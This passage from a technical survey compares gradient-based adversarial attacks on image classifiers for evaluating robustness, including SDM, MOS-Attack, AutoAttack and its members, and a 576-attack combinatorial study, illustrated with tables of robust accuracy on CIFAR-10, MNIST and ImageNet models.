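Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) uses a longer sequence, designed to avoid images that have a high loss but that the model still classifies correctly. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two altered CIFAR-10 images. The model still classifies the first correctly, despite its higher loss of 1.196, because the correct class has a probability of 30.3% and the best wrong class has only 20.2%. The second has a loss of 1.057 but is misclassified, with 34.7% on the correct class and 57.5% on a wrong one. The second attack lowered the correct class's probability less, but it put most of the remainder on a single wrong class.

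SDM does these two jobs one after the other. Its first stage simply lowers the correct class's probability, p_y. As long as the model is still right, each later stage n maximizes

Lₙ = −(p_y − p_τ) / (p_τ − p₍ₙ₎),

where p_τ is the probability of the best wrong class and p₍ₙ₎ is the nth-highest probability of any class. The attack can raise this loss by narrowing the gap between the correct class and the best wrong one, or by lowering the nth-ranked class. In the first image above, the third-ranked class has a probability of 9.8%, so L₃ is −0.96. If that probability fell to 5% and the top two stayed the same, L₃ would rise to −0.66.

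DLR also rewards the attack for lowering a third class's logit, even though that doesn't help any other class. But probabilities add up to 1, so lowering the third class's probability must raise that of at least one other class. That could be the correct class, but the numerator discourages this. In stage 2, the second-ranked class is the best wrong class, so the denominator contains only a tiny constant to prevent division by zero, and the loss acts as a margin loss on probabilities.

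After the last stage, SDM returns to the first. A 500-step run consists of four cycles of five 25-step stages. Liu and colleagues compared this with 500 steps of PGD, 500 steps of a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack limited to the same budget, and ten 50-step runs of APGD. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one type of network, trained in four ways. MART, HAT and LOAT are variants of adversarial training.

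| Training method | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | APGD | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 43.45% | 43.72% | 42.72% | 41.21% |
| MART | 51.53% | 46.30% | 50.63% | 45.57% |
| HAT | 53.09% | 49.37% | 52.34% | 47.08% |
| LOAT | 54.90% | 50.72% | 54.04% | 48.96% |

SDM's lead of about five points over APGD on the last three networks exaggerates the benefit of the sequence. APGD's results there are close to PGD's, which suggests that APGD was using cross-entropy. The Carlini–Wagner attack also gained most of those five points, and SDM beat it by 0.7 to 2.5 points across the four networks.

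An SDM step took about 10% longer than a PGD step on CIFAR-10, but SDM needed far fewer steps, so the extra time per step doesn't explain its lead. On the network with standard adversarial training, ten steps of SDM reduced robust accuracy to 43.13%, lower than PGD reached in 500 steps. Twenty steps reduced it to 41.66%, lower than APGD reached in 500.

Another test checked whether SDM fixes the problem it was designed for. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, PGD failed on 190 images that the Carlini–Wagner attack broke. PGD's failed versions of these images had higher cross-entropy than Carlini–Wagner's successful ones, by an average of 0.105. SDM failed on only 20 of the 190.

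Liu and colleagues chose how to divide the steps into cycles and stages by testing on some of the same networks, which could have favoured SDM. The division mattered in ten-step runs, where two options differed by 1.8 points on one network. But with 50 steps, the four options tested were within 0.1 points of each other, so tuning probably explains little of SDM's lead at 500 steps. On CIFAR-10, APGD was slightly stronger than SDM at perturbation budgets of 16/255 and above, although the paper's text describes SDM as the strongest at every budget. Both attacks succeeded on more than 92% of the images at those budgets.

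### Optimizing several losses at once

An attack can also use several losses at every step instead of alternating between them. *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) combined eight: cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR, a modified cross-entropy and four formulas that earlier researchers had found by automated search.

The attack works on a small set of altered copies of the image. For each of its eight losses, it finds the highest value among the copies, then tries to raise the lowest of these eight values. Suppose there are two copies and two losses. Copy A scores 3.0 on the first loss and 0.1 on the second, and copy B scores 1.0 and 0.5. The highest values are 3.0 and 0.5, so the attack tries to raise the second loss, mainly by changing copy B. One copy can therefore score high on some losses while another scores high on the rest.

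Switching abruptly between losses would make the search oscillate, so MOS-Attack maximizes a smooth approximation:

g = −μ log Σᵢ [ Σₖ exp(fᵢ(δₖ)/μ) ]⁻¹

Here fᵢ(δₖ) is the value of loss i for copy k, and μ sets the amount of smoothing. The attack updates all the copies with APGD's step rule.

Guo and colleagues tested MOS-Attack on 12 CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models. With five copies and 50 steps, it lowered robust accuracy by 1.85 to 3.78 points more than five 50-step runs of APGD with cross-entropy. Compared with eight APGD runs that each used a different loss, MOS-Attack was better on ten models and worse on seven, and the difference was never more than 0.2 points.

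For each model, the paper lists a single loss beside the result of the eight runs, which suggests that the figure is the best run's result and not the total for all eight. If so, one well-chosen loss did about as well as eight together. The best loss was always one of the four from automated search. But an attacker wouldn't know which of the four to choose for a new model, and MOS-Attack removes the need to choose.

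The choice of losses mattered more than their number. On one large CIFAR-10 network, a version with cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR gave 68.53% robust accuracy. Replacing these with three of the searched losses lowered it to 66.40%, a slightly stronger attack than using all eight with five copies, which gave 66.49%.

The figure for the three familiar losses is also no better than the 68.38% that APGD reached on that network with cross-entropy alone. Yet Antoniou and colleagues found that the same three losses worked well in sequence. They also ran PGD on a weighted sum of cross-entropy and CW. With both weightings they tried, this was weaker than the two-stage sequence on all 15 CIFAR-10 models. Changing the loss partway through a search therefore seems to have a benefit that blending the losses lacks.

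### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is the best-known side-by-side combination. Croce and Hein chose four attacks that search in different ways and fixed all their settings, so nobody has to tune them for a new defence.

| Member | How it searches | Most work per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | Moves away from the correct class | 100 steps |
| APGD, targeted DLR | Aims at nine wrong classes in turn | 900 steps |
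| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest change that causes an error, for nine wrong classes in turn | 900 steps |
| Square Attack | Tries random coloured squares, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

The members run in this order, and each one attacks only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. This saves time, but each member still starts from the original image or a random point near it, not from another member's result.

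An ensemble's gain over its best attack depends on how much the attacks overlap in the images they break. Liu and colleagues measured this overlap for two attacks on their CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training. PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack both broke 54.71% of the images. Only PGD broke a further 1.84%, and only Carlini–Wagner broke a further 1.57%. Neither attack was clearly better than the other, but together they left 41.88% robust accuracy, compared with 43.45% for PGD alone.

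Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure on 48 of the 49 models with no random component, by more than 10 points on 13 and by more than 30 points on eight. It also gave a lower figure in all nine settings they tried with randomised defences. The original evaluations had used many different attacks, some poorly tuned, so these drops don't measure AutoAttack's advantage over a careful PGD test.

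Results for the separate members show more directly what combining them adds. All the models in the next table are CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
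| A 2019 defence by Wang and Zhang | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| A 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

On the first two models, which have ordinary adversarial training, the ensemble was at most 0.24 points stronger than its best member. On Wang and Zhang's model it was 2.17 points stronger, because two members with similar results had broken partly different images. The last two rows show that a diverse ensemble protects against the failure of a single attack. Testing Pang and colleagues' model using only APGD with cross-entropy would have given a robust accuracy of 89%, although the model has no robustness.

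Across all 49 models, targeted APGD was never more than 12 points behind the best member. The largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

### Which members matter

In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) added the attacks in AutoAttack one at a time to see what each contributed. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four models, three of them adversarially trained and the fourth a k-winners-take-all network with misleading gradients. They counted every forward or backward pass through a model as a query. The table shows results for one of the adversarially trained models and the k-winners-take-all network, under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

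| Members used | Adversarially trained model | Average queries per image | k-winners-take-all | Average queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 71.4% | 196 | 35.7% | 142 |
| Plus targeted APGD | 67.8% | 1,440 | 24.4% | 629 |
| Plus FAB | 67.8% | 3,290 | 24.4% | 1,267 |
| Plus Square Attack | 67.8% | 6,683 | 13.5% | 1,818 |

On one adversarially trained model, the last two attacks used 78% of the queries and found no new errors. On the other two adversarially trained models, robust accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points after the first two attacks. Square Attack was essential on the fourth model, where it lowered robust accuracy by nearly 11 points.

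Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two versions of APGD on standard robust models and saving the full ensemble for cases where the gradients may be misleading. But a developer may not know which case applies, because a new defence can mask gradients even when its designers did not intend it to.

### Do ensembles win only by using more compute?

AutoAttack can use 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries on an image, while a typical PGD test uses between 20 and 100 steps. Critics could reasonably suspect that PGD would match AutoAttack with as much computation.

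Antoniou and colleagues tested this directly by giving every method 100 steps. They compared running PGD for 100 steps on one loss with running it for 50 steps on each of two losses, either side by side or in sequence. The table shows the CIFAR-10 models that gained the most and the least from running the losses side by side, and one in between.

| Model | 100 steps, cross-entropy | 100 steps, CW | 50 of each, side by side | 50 of each, in sequence |
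|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fast form of adversarial training | 47.14% | 46.62% | 44.81% | 44.56% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.09% | 60.86% | 60.18% | 60.00% |
| A ResNet-18 by Addepalli and colleagues | 56.00% | 51.88% | 51.78% | 51.45% |

The side-by-side version beat the better single loss on all 15 models, by 0.1 to 1.8 points and about 0.8 on average, without using extra compute. Running the two losses in sequence did better still on all 15, by a further 0.3 points on average. The sequence starts its second stage where the first 50 steps ended, whereas the side-by-side version discards those steps' progress on an image unless they caused an error.

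This test didn't include two 50-step runs on the same loss from different starting points, but Guo and colleagues' results suggest that those would have added little. Running APGD with cross-entropy five times instead of once lowered robust accuracy by only 0.10 to 0.27 points on their 17 models. MOS-Attack with a single copy needs about a fifth as many passes through the model as those five runs, yet it brought robust accuracy at least 1.6 points lower than they did on every model.

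Two of these papers also seem to have tested the same CIFAR-10 network, since both describe a WideResNet-28-10 from the same source and both report 70.28% under one run of APGD with cross-entropy. Many methods can therefore be roughly compared on one model. ACG in the table is similar to APGD but chooses its directions by the conjugate gradient method, which combines the current gradient with earlier ones.

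| Attack | Most gradient steps per image | Robust accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy, five runs | 250 | 70.09% | Guo and colleagues |
| APGD, DLR | 100 | 68.23% | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |
| ACG, margin loss, five runs | 500 | 68.08% | Guo and colleagues |
| MOS-Attack, one copy | 50 | 67.75% | Guo and colleagues |
| MOS-Attack, five copies | 250 | 67.51% | Guo and colleagues |
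| Variant A+ | 100 | 67.44% | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |
| APGD with eight losses, five runs each | 2,000 | 67.33% | Guo and colleagues |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 900 | 67.29% | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |

Running more steps on one loss made little difference. Variant A+, with 100 steps, beat ACG, with 500, by 0.64 points. But the table also supports a narrower version of the objection, that large ensembles use a great deal of compute to find the last few errors. The strongest attack in the table used nine times as many steps as A+ and gained only 0.15 points.

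Adding other attacks to an already strong one can help even less. On this network, Al-Najjar and Jelasity also paired targeted APGD with each of the five untargeted attacks. The pairs gave between 67.25% and 67.31%, compared with 67.29% for targeted APGD alone. Some pairs look slightly worse than one of their members, which should be impossible. This is probably because targeted APGD starts from random points, so its run inside a pair differed from its run alone. Targeted APGD took about seven times as long as one untargeted run. Its strength on this network comes much more from trying each wrong class than from being paired with another attack.

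PGD can sometimes match AutoAttack with enough compute. In Croce and Hein's test, AutoAttack beat every published figure except one, from a PGD variant that reduced robust accuracy to 52.81%, compared with AutoAttack's 52.84%. The variant used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or up to 36,000 gradient steps per image. That is about 19 times AutoAttack's maximum, though AutoAttack also makes Square Attack's 5,000 queries.

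*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that, on ImageNet, PGD with a fixed step size typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy found by RobustBench's ensemble, with much less computation. Other measurements show larger gaps. On Antoniou and colleagues' four ImageNet models, PGD with cross-entropy was 1.8 to 3.9 points behind a two-stage sequence with the same number of steps. Liu and colleagues measured 32.7% robust accuracy under PGD and 29.5% under AutoAttack on Swin-L, a large ImageNet model. The disagreement could come from different losses, budgets or models. For example, PGD with a margin loss would be closer to the ensemble on many models.

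The Swin-L test also shows how much time an efficient sequence can save. SDM reached 29.7%, only 0.2 points short of AutoAttack. Its ImageNet test took 3.1 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 111.9 hours for AutoAttack.

Ensembles can also use less compute if they divide it better among their attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to decide how many queries each attack should get, and tested the resulting ensembles on 13 models that the search had not used. It scored each ensemble over a range of perturbation budgets, by how close it came to the smallest successful changes that any attack in the paper's pool had found. AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries per image at a single perturbation budget. With a limit of 4,000 queries, the new ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack's score on 12 of the 13 models under ℓ2 and on nine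 under ℓ∞, though the differences under ℓ∞ were mostly a few tenths of a percentage point. Some attacks received only 100 or 200 queries because running them longer rarely improved the result.

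## What a test of 576 attacks found

Researchers usually test only the hybrid attacks they expect to work. At the USENIX Security conference in August 2023, Sheatsley and colleagues presented a study in which they built every combination of a fixed set of parts, 576 attacks in all, and ranked them. Other researchers had already published eight of these attacks. On an MNIST classifier, 48 of the 191 other ℓ∞ attacks ranked above PGD, and the best needed a budget about a quarter smaller than PGD's.

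### Surfaces and travelers

Sheatsley and colleagues divide each attack into a surface and a traveler. The surface takes the current image and gives a direction to move in. The traveler is how the attack moves, including where it starts and how it turns each direction into a step.

The surface starts with the gradient of a loss. A saliency map can then modify that gradient, for example by pointing it at the nearest class boundary, as DeepFool does. The norm then determines the form of the direction, which is the same as in PGD for ℓ∞ and ℓ2. Under ℓ0, which counts changed pixels, the attack keeps only the largest entry of the gradient, so it changes one pixel at a time.

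The traveler may start at a random point and may use Carlini and Wagner's change of variables, which searches over a tanh variable instead of the pixel values. An optimizer then takes the steps.

| Part | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy, CW, DLR, or the correct class's logit alone | 4 |
| Saliency map | None, DeepFool's, or the Jacobian map | 3 |
| Norm | ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | 3 |
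| Optimizer | Fixed steps, Adam, APGD's, or FAB's | 4 |
| Random start | On or off | 2 |
| Change of variables | On or off | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, or 192 for each norm.

An attack that uses only the correct class's logit lowers that logit and ignores the wrong classes. Adam, a standard optimizer for training networks, gives each pixel its own step size. Whenever the model misclassifies the image, FAB's optimizer moves it part of the way back toward the original to search for a smaller change.

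The Jacobian map comes from an ℓ0 attack called the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA). The map scores each pixel by how much changing it lowers the correct class's logit and raises the others. If raising a pixel lowers the correct logit at a rate of 2 and raises the total of the other logits at a rate of 3, the pixel's score is 2 × 3 = 6. If the correct logit and that total moved in the same direction, the score would be 0.

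The eight known attacks are all combinations of these parts:

| Attack | Loss | Saliency map | Norm | Optimizer | Random start | Change of variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | Cross-entropy | None | ℓ∞ | Fixed steps | No | No |
| PGD | Cross-entropy | None | ℓ∞ | Fixed steps | Yes | No |
| APGD, cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | None | ℓ∞ | APGD's | Yes | No |
| APGD, DLR | DLR | None | ℓ∞ | APGD's | Yes | No |
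| JSMA | Correct logit | Jacobian | ℓ0 | Fixed steps | No | No |
| DeepFool | Correct logit | DeepFool's | ℓ2 | Fixed steps | No | No |
| FAB | Correct logit | DeepFool's | ℓ2 | FAB's | No | No |
| Carlini–Wagner | CW | None | ℓ2 | Adam | No | Yes |

### The budget needed to break an MNIST model

The first test used an ordinarily trained MNIST network. Almost any attack can break such a network if the budget is large enough, so Sheatsley and colleagues measured the smallest budget at which each attack pushed accuracy below 1%. They ran every attack for 1,000 steps, repeated this ten times and took the median. Budgets are scaled from 0 to 1, so an ℓ0 budget of 0.10 lets an attack change about a tenth of the pixels.

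| Norm | Best known attack | Its rank | Its budget | Top-ranked attack | Its parts | Its budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | JSMA | 30th | 0.17 | 171 | Adam, DLR, no map | 0.10 |
| ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner | 69th | 0.24 | 460 | APGD's optimizer, DLR, no map | 0.12 |
| ℓ∞ | APGD, DLR | 17th | 0.24 | 449 | APGD's optimizer, cross-entropy, DeepFool's map | 0.22 |

None of the three winners used a random start or the change of variables. Among the other known ℓ∞ attacks, the basic iterative method ranked 40th with a budget of 0.28. APGD with cross-entropy ranked 48th and PGD ranked 49th, both with a budget of 0.29.

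These are the best results out of 192 for each norm, and picking the best of many candidates tends to exaggerate an attack's advantage. Under ℓ∞, attack 449 tied with three others at 0.22, and the next seven needed 0.23, so a different one of these could easily come first on another MNIST network. The evidence that DeepFool's map helps is stronger than the evidence that attack 449 is the best, because the top ten ℓ∞ attacks all used the map, which would be an unlikely coincidence if it made no difference.

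Under ℓ2, the winner, attack 460, needed half the budget of the best known attack, a gap too large to attribute to luck. But attack 460 isn't very new. It tied with attack 532, which is the same except for a random start, and attack 532 is APGD with DLR under the ℓ2 norm. Croce and Hein's own APGD code can already run under ℓ2, but Sheatsley and colleagues list APGD as a known attack only under ℓ∞, so they count its ℓ2 form as new.

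Seven attacks tied for first place under ℓ0. A random start made attacks much less effective there, because it changes many pixels before the search begins. Adding a random start to attack 171 raised the budget it needed from 0.10 to 0.60.

Of the 576 attacks, 290 reduced accuracy to below 1% at some budget, but none of the 144 that used FAB's optimizer did. The paper's text gives this optimizer as one reason that some new attacks beat the known ones under ℓ∞, but the full ranking doesn't support that explanation.

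### Changing one part of PGD

The full ranking also shows the effect of changing only one part of PGD, which can be done in ten ways under ℓ∞.

| Change to PGD | Budget needed |
|---|---|
| Use DeepFool's map | 0.23 |
| Use the DLR loss | 0.25 |
| Use the correct class's logit as the loss | 0.25 |
| Use the CW loss | 0.27 |
| Leave out the random start | 0.28 |
| No change | 0.29 |
| Use APGD's optimizer | 0.29 |
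| Use the Jacobian map | 0.30 |
| Use Adam | 0.36 |
| Add the change of variables | 0.86 |
| Use FAB's optimizer | Accuracy never fell below 1% |

Replacing a part of PGD made the attack stronger in five of ten cases and weaker in four. All three alternative losses helped, but none of the alternative optimizers did.

Using DeepFool's map and leaving out the random start lowered the budget to 0.22, the same as attack 449. APGD's optimizer therefore added no visible benefit to the winning combination. The basic iterative method from 2016 would have tied for first place if only its map had been replaced with DeepFool's.

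Every attack in this ranking had 1,000 steps, regardless of how much computation each step took. DeepFool's map needs a gradient for each class, so on MNIST one step takes roughly ten times as much gradient computation as a step of PGD. APGD with DLR and no random start used one gradient per step and needed a budget of 0.23. An attacker with limited time might well prefer it to attack 449, although Sheatsley and colleagues report that most attacks settled within 100 steps.

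A series of single changes also turns the Carlini–Wagner attack into the ℓ2 winner. The original attack needed a budget of 0.24. Removing the change of variables lowered this to 0.17, which was more than half of the total improvement. Replacing Adam with APGD's optimizer then lowered it to 0.14, and replacing the CW loss with DLR lowered it to 0.12.

### When good parts combine badly

The best loss depended on the saliency map. The next table shows the budgets for 12 ℓ∞ attacks that all used APGD's optimizer without a random start or a change of variables.

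| Loss | No map | DeepFool's map | Jacobian map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| CW | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Correct class's logit | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| DLR | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

DLR was the best loss without a map and by far the worst with one. Cross-entropy was the worst loss without a map, but tied for the best with DeepFool's map. Using either DLR or DeepFool's map in PGD improved the attack, but using both raised the budget it needed to 0.57, about twice that of PGD.

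So testing each part separately and keeping the ones that help isn't enough. Sheatsley and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every combination, but the number of attacks multiplies with each new part.

### The Pareto Ensemble Attack

Ranking attacks by the budget they need to reduce accuracy to 1% has a serious flaw, because the last few images can decide the result. DeepFool and FAB both failed the test under ℓ2 because they left slightly too many images unbroken. Yet they broke most images with tiny changes, and Sheatsley and colleagues considered them clearly superior to the other attacks. Under ℓ∞, one attack passed the test with a budget of 0.97, which allows almost any change to the image.

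Sheatsley and colleagues therefore used a second score that covers the whole range of budgets. They plotted a curve of the model's accuracy against the budget for each attack, then traced the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget. They called this lower boundary the Pareto Ensemble Attack. An attack's score is the area between its curve and the boundary, so lower is better, and a score of 0 would mean the attack was the best at every budget.

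A made-up example with three attacks shows how the score works.

| Budget | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Pareto Ensemble Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Attack A is 10 points above the boundary at each of the last two budgets. If each row covers a strip of the graph 0.1 wide, attack A's area is 0.1 × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.02. The areas for B and C are 0.07 and 0.09. Attack A has the smallest area and therefore the best score, although only B passes the 1% test.

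None of the 576 attacks was best at every budget. An attacker who knows the budget in advance might therefore choose a different attack from one who doesn't.

At each budget, the Pareto Ensemble Attack takes the result of the single best attack. Unlike AutoAttack, it doesn't add up the images that different attacks break, so the boundary understates what all 576 attacks could do together.

AttackBench, a later benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, uses a similar score but builds the boundary from the smallest successful change found for each image. The score is the area above an attack's curve, up to the model's original accuracy, divided by the area above the boundary. In the made-up example, A would score 94% if the boundary were the same. AttackBench tested larger CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, and no attack scored 100% on those either. The highest ℓ∞ score on CIFAR-10 was 97.6%, for APGD with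 a targeted loss.

Sheatsley and colleagues could also charge an attack for its computing time. They define the cost of an adversarial example as

cost = size of the change + θ × time,

where θ sets how much time matters. If θ is 0, only the size of the change counts. If θ is 2, an attack with a change of 0.20 and a time of 0.10 costs 0.40, the same as a free attack that changes the image by 0.40.

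### Why DeepFool failed the 1% test

Sheatsley and colleagues could not explain why DeepFool and FAB failed the 1% test, but their full ranking helps locate the problem. Among the ℓ2 attacks without the change of variables, all eight that combined DeepFool's map with fixed steps failed, as did all eight that combined it with APGD's optimizer. All eight with Adam passed. When Adam replaced the fixed steps in DeepFool itself, the attack needed a budget of only 0.16, compared with 0.24 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The direction was evidently good enough to break nearly every image, so the problem was probably how the optimizer used it.

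The step size may have contributed to the failures. Sheatsley and colleagues later released a code library, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. According to its notes, DeepFool's map already sets the length of each step, so the library fixes the ordinary step size at 1 when the optimizer can't adapt it. All of the library's attacks often push accuracy below 1% with about 100 steps and a budget of 15%, according to the same notes. The library still includes FAB's optimizer, so at least some of the original failures may have come from the implementation.

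### Which parts won most often

To find out which parts generally help, Sheatsley and colleagues compared the area scores of attacks that differed in only one part. They used three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing) and four datasets of measurements, two of network traffic, one of phishing websites and one of malware. The results below are for ordinarily trained models. The attack rankings changed considerably on adversarially trained ones.

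Each test checked whether one option beat another under a certain condition. For example, one test compared cross-entropy with the CW loss when the change of variables was off, and cross-entropy scored better in 61% of the pairs. The condition could be a dataset, an option for another part, or a way of measuring cost. The 63 ways of measuring cost combined three norms with 21 values of θ from 0 to 2. In all, each of the 20 possible pairs of options had 84 to 86 conditions, which made 1,690 tests.

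With so many tests, some would look significant by chance at the usual thresholds. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below about 0.01 divided by 1,690, and 1,536 tests still met this threshold.

| Part | Significant tests | Options favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | 503 of 504 | Adam in 50%, fixed steps in 33%, APGD's in 16% |
| Loss | 472 of 504 | Correct class's logit in 224, cross-entropy in 161, CW in 87, DLR in none |
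| Norm used for the steps | 205 of 255 | ℓ∞ in 163, ℓ0 in 34, ℓ2 in 8 |
| Saliency map | 187 of 255 | No map in 131, one of the two maps in 56 |
| Change of variables | 86 of 86 | Leaving it out in all 86 |
| Random start | 83 of 86 | Using one in 51, leaving it out in 32 |

Adam won 50% of the optimizer tests and was included in only half of them, so it won nearly every test it was in. The other percentages fit a strict order in which fixed steps came second, APGD's optimizer third and FAB's last.

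The change of variables brought no improvement, so Sheatsley and colleagues left it out of their code library. This agrees with the MNIST ranking, where adding it to PGD nearly tripled the budget. Without it, the library has 432 attacks instead of 576, even with a third option for the starting point.

ℓ∞ steps sometimes won even when the cost was an ℓ2 distance. They beat ℓ2 steps in 21 of the 42 tests of this kind that Sheatsley and colleagues report. The best way to take steps is therefore not always the one that matches the budget.

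Most of the 86 tests on the change of variables compared the same kinds of attack and varied only θ, so the tests are not very independent. An option that does badly at θ = 1.0 will probably do badly at 1.1 too. The result is better described as one consistent finding on seven datasets than as 86 separate ones.

Computing time also strongly influenced the results, because 60 of the 63 ways of scoring the attacks counted it. This puts DeepFool's map at a disadvantage, since the map needs a gradient for every class. That may be one reason attacks without a map won most of these tests, although the top ten ℓ∞ attacks in the MNIST ranking all used DeepFool's map and were scored without counting computing time.

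The options that do best on average also don't necessarily make the best attack. Attack 218 combines the option with the best average for each part, which means Adam, the correct class's logit, no map, ℓ∞ steps, a random start and no change of variables. In the MNIST ranking it needed a budget of 0.29 and came 50th, one place below PGD. The averages include many poor combinations, so they partly reflect how hard an option is to misuse.

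In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues found that none of the attacks in first place used a fixed step size, and that the best attacks used Adam or momentum only occasionally. This result differs from the component tests but doesn't directly contradict them, because they compared whole attacks and did not swap optimizers while keeping the other parts the same.

### A faulty loss on two-class tasks

DLR was part of the winning MNIST attacks under both ℓ0 and ℓ2, but it won no significant tests. This is partly because it worked poorly with the saliency maps and partly because Sheatsley and colleagues changed its formula.

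DLR's formula uses the third-ranked logit, but some of the seven datasets have only two classes, such as phishing and legitimate websites. For these, Sheatsley and colleagues used the second-ranked logit instead. This fixes the loss at −1 for every input that the model classifies correctly, so the loss doesn't change as an input gets closer to being misclassified. Programs often add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which would give the loss a very slight slope, but it would still guide the attack poorly.

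The tests on two-class datasets therefore say little about DLR as Croce and Hein designed it.

### Simplified attacks and small networks

Sheatsley and colleagues simplified several other known attacks to fit them into one framework. The original Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the weight that best balances causing an error against keeping the change small. This search takes many runs, which would have made it hard to compare the attack's running time with the others', so they fixed the weight at 1. The budget of 0.24 is therefore for a weaker version, and the original might have come closer to the ℓ2 winner.

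They also changed JSMA to alter single pixels instead of pairs, and report that their version was at least as effective as the original. They removed the part of FAB's update that pulls each step toward the original image, but kept the backward step after a misclassification. They left out the versions of DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack designed for other norms.

Changes of this size can greatly affect an attack's results. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attribute large differences between versions of the same attack to details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. In AttackBench's ImageNet tests under ℓ∞, the original APGD code scored 39.1% with cross-entropy, while another library's version, which uses DLR by default, scored 97%. So a known attack's rank in the 576-attack study applies only to the version that Sheatsley and colleagues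 built.

All 576 attacks were untargeted, so none of them tried each wrong class in turn. The attack in AutoAttack that is strongest on most models works that way. Sheatsley and colleagues expected targeted versions to rank in much the same order, but they didn't test this. A targeted version of APGD might have beaten all 576.

The networks were small even for 2023. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a layer of 128 units. The phishing network had a single hidden layer of 15 units. Only the CIFAR-10 network was much larger, with up to 512 filters per layer.

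AttackBench's tests on larger models partly check the ℓ∞ results. On CIFAR-10, the two APGD attacks scored 97.6% and 97.5%, ahead of the basic iterative method at 94.6%. This is consistent with the MNIST results, where APGD with DLR was the strongest known ℓ∞ attack. One library's version of DeepFool scored only 46.8%, among the five worst. But AttackBench ran DeepFool as a complete attack, which stops as soon as it causes an error, and did not try its direction with another attack's optimizer. It is therefore unknown whether attack 449 would still beat APGD on a large network.

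## How the best attack changes with the dataset, the norm and the model

An attack that does well on one model can be among the worst on another. Sheatsley and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing their rankings of 576 attacks across seven datasets, three norms, and ordinary and adversarially trained models. In some studies of tabular data and image segmentation, the usual attacks fail for reasons that don't show up in tests on image classifiers.

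### How far the rankings carried over

A Spearman rank correlation measures how similar two rankings of the same items are. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Sheatsley and colleagues ranked the attacks by their area scores, which cover all budgets. They published the correlations between rankings as shaded heat maps without numbers, so only the broad pattern is clear. Repeated trials on the same model gave very similar rankings, so chance doesn't explain the differences between settings.

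| Norm used to measure the change | Rankings on different datasets, leaving out CIFAR-10 | Rankings on MNIST with and without computing time |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Similar | Quite different |
| ℓ2 | Moderately similar | Increasingly different as time counts for more |
| ℓ∞ | Almost the same for closely related datasets, less similar for others | Similar |

Under ℓ∞, the attack rankings agreed closely between MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and between the two network-intrusion datasets, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. CIFAR-10's rankings matched no other dataset's under any norm. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this to its larger images, but they also used a much deeper network for CIFAR-10 than for any other dataset. Their MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks had the same convolutional layers, which may partly explain why those rankings agreed so well. The experiment can't separate the effect of the data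 from that of the network.

The attacks ranked differently under different norms, and the rankings differed most between ℓ0 and ℓ∞. This is partly because ℓ0 counts the pixels changed, while ℓ∞ measures the largest change to any pixel. Turning ten pixels of an MNIST image from black to white is about 1% of the largest possible ℓ0 change but all of the largest possible ℓ∞ change. Shifting every pixel by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, is only 3% of the largest possible ℓ∞ change but 100% of the largest possible ℓ0 change.

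Attack rankings also differed more between datasets when computing time was counted, except under ℓ0, where counting it had little effect. One likely reason is that attacks that need a gradient for every class take far more computing time on a ten-class dataset than on a two-class one, while an ordinary PGD step needs only one gradient on either.

### What adversarial training changed

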